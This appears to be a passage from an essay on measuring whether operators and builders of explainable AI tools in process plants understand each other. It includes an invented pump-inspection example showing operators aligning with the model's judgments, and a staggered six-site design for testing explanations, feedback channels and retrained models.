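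Adoption has similar problems as a measure of understanding. ITEA's *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries*, a summary from the research programme behind the EXPLAIN project, reports that one partner now sells a vibration-monitoring tool and another uses an inspection tool internally. This suggests that somebody finds the tools worth having, but it doesn't show that operators and builders understand each other, because a company can buy a tool for other reasons and require its staff to use it.

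Low adoption is also poor evidence of failure. Kayande and colleagues cite a 2005 report that only 5 to 6% of retailers used models to set prices, although such models were known to improve results.

### Four better measures

A plant can test understanding more directly, but each test covers only one of the gaps.

| Measure | How to test it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Users can predict the model's output | Show operators old cases and ask whether the model raised an alarm | The score may rise because the model changed |
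| Builders can predict users' objections | Before a review, ask builders which alarms operators will dispute and why | Operators may stop objecting because nobody listens |
| Builders fix the problems that users report | Count confirmed problems that builders fixed within a month and that haven't returned | Builders may fix the easy ones and reject the rest |
| Decisions improve | Compare operators' decisions with later inspections | Results take months, and other changes affect them |

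The least familiar test is whether builders can predict users' objections. Suppose a builder predicts that operators will dispute ten of 50 alarms, and the operators dispute 12, including six of those ten. The builder foresaw half of the objections, and 60% of the predictions were right. The builder should also predict the reasons. A builder who expects an operator to object because a vibration reading was low hasn't understood an operator who objects because the pump was in its cleaning cycle.

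When operators get better at predicting the model, either they have learned something or the builder has changed the model to behave as they expected. The builder can find out which by running the new model on the cases from the first test. If the operators' original answers match the new model's outputs much better than the old model's, most of the improvement came from the change to the model.

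The fundraising method can show what operators believe without asking them to describe it. They could rate the risk of old pump cases, and software could work out how much weight they give each reading. This would be practical for four or five readings, but forty would require far more ratings than anyone has time to give.

### Forty decisions before and after

In this invented example, a team of operators judges 40 past pump cases before the plant introduces a feedback loop and 40 comparable ones six months later. For each case, they first say whether they think the pump was faulty, then whether they think the model called it faulty. Technicians' reports show which pumps were actually faulty. The model classifies 27 of the 40 pumps in each set correctly.

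| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the model's output correctly | 22 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Judged the pump correctly | 30 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Judged the pump correctly when the model was right | 21 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| Judged the pump correctly when the model was wrong | 9 of 13 | 4 of 13 |

The operators now understand the model much better but make slightly worse decisions. If the model called half the pumps faulty, they could have predicted about 20 of its outputs by guessing, so at first they barely knew what it would do. Their own judgments have also moved towards the model's, from agreeing with it on about 25 pumps before (21 + 4) to about 33 afterwards (24 + 9). As a result, they got three more pumps right where the model was right and five fewer where it was wrong.

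The operators didn't have to give up their own judgment to understand the model better. An operator who understands a model well can predict that it will raise an alarm and still say that the pump is sound. Before the loop, the operators disagreed with the model about 15 pumps and were right about nine of them. The plant should have looked at those nine cases first to find out what the operators knew that wasn't captured in the model. Instead, the loop mostly taught the operators to reach the same conclusions as the model.

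Operators' accuracy in predicting the model rose by 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 49. Their correct judgments fell by five points, but with only 40 cases in each set, the true change could be anything from a fall of 25 to a rise of 15. The plant can conclude that operators have learned how the model behaves. It has no evidence that their decisions have improved, and it would need several hundred cases to tell whether those decisions have become worse.

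### Testing a whole loop

A complete loop includes an explanation, a way to report problems, and a model that changes in response. The fundraising experiment tested only what users learned from the system. The Siemens inspection trial, which the World Economic Forum (2023) published as a case for explainable AI, varied only the explanation.

None of the published accounts of the European Central Bank's loop, the ScottishPower turbine project, the three organisations above, CNH and EXPLAIN includes a controlled or before-and-after measurement of a whole loop. A manager therefore can't tell from them how much a loop improves decisions, or which part is worth paying for. These are only a handful of projects, and other companies may well have run such tests.

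A company with several sites could find out by introducing the parts at different times. The explanation (E) is the simplest part. The feedback channel (C) includes reports, replies, and repairs to sensors and screens. The retrained model (R) is trained on corrections from a separate pilot site, so it is ready before the other sites have sent any. Every site starts with only the old model's output, and managers draw lots to assign each site to a row.

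| Site | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | E | E, C | E, C, R | E, C, R |
| 2 | – | C | C, R | E, C, R | E, C, R |
| 3 | – | R | E, R | E, C, R | E, C, R |
| 4 | – | – | E | E, R | E, C, R |
| 5 | – | – | C | E, C | E, C, R |
| 6 | – | – | R | C, R | E, C, R |

The six sites add the parts in all six possible orders, so no part always comes first or last. Sites 4 to 6 wait an extra quarter so that the number of parts doesn't rise in step with the calendar at every site. Without this delay, nobody could separate the benefit of the loop from the effects of a mild winter or a general improvement in maintenance.

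Suppose operators at every site make 20 wrong decisions per 100 pump checks in the first quarter. In the second quarter, the waiting sites average 18, site 1 makes 16, site 2 makes 18 and site 3 makes 13. The waiting sites improved by 2 without any new part, so we subtract 2 from the improvement at each of the other sites. The estimated benefit is then 2 fewer wrong decisions per 100 checks from the explanation at site 1, none from the feedback channel at site 2 and 5 from the retrained model at site 3.

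These estimates are rough because, with 300 checks per site each quarter, each has a standard error of about 3.7 wrong decisions per 100. Analysing all five quarters together lowers this to about 2, if the effects are additive and the sites would otherwise have changed in the same way. The company would then have a good chance of detecting a reduction of about 6 wrong decisions per 100, but not one of 2.

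The company should choose the pumps for the 300 checks without regard to the model's alarms. The retrained model will raise different alarms from the old one, so a comparison based only on alarms would include easier cases in some quarters than in others. Each site should also keep the same version of the model until the next planned change, or the company won't be able to separate the effect of the retrained model from that of the feedback channel.

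A company with only one site could compare shifts instead. But operators talk at handover, and when one shift reports a faulty sensor, the repair also helps the next shift, so the comparison would probably understate how useful the feedback channel is. Whatever the schedule, the company should fix a dangerous fault everywhere as soon as someone finds it, and record the date so that the analysis can account for the fix.
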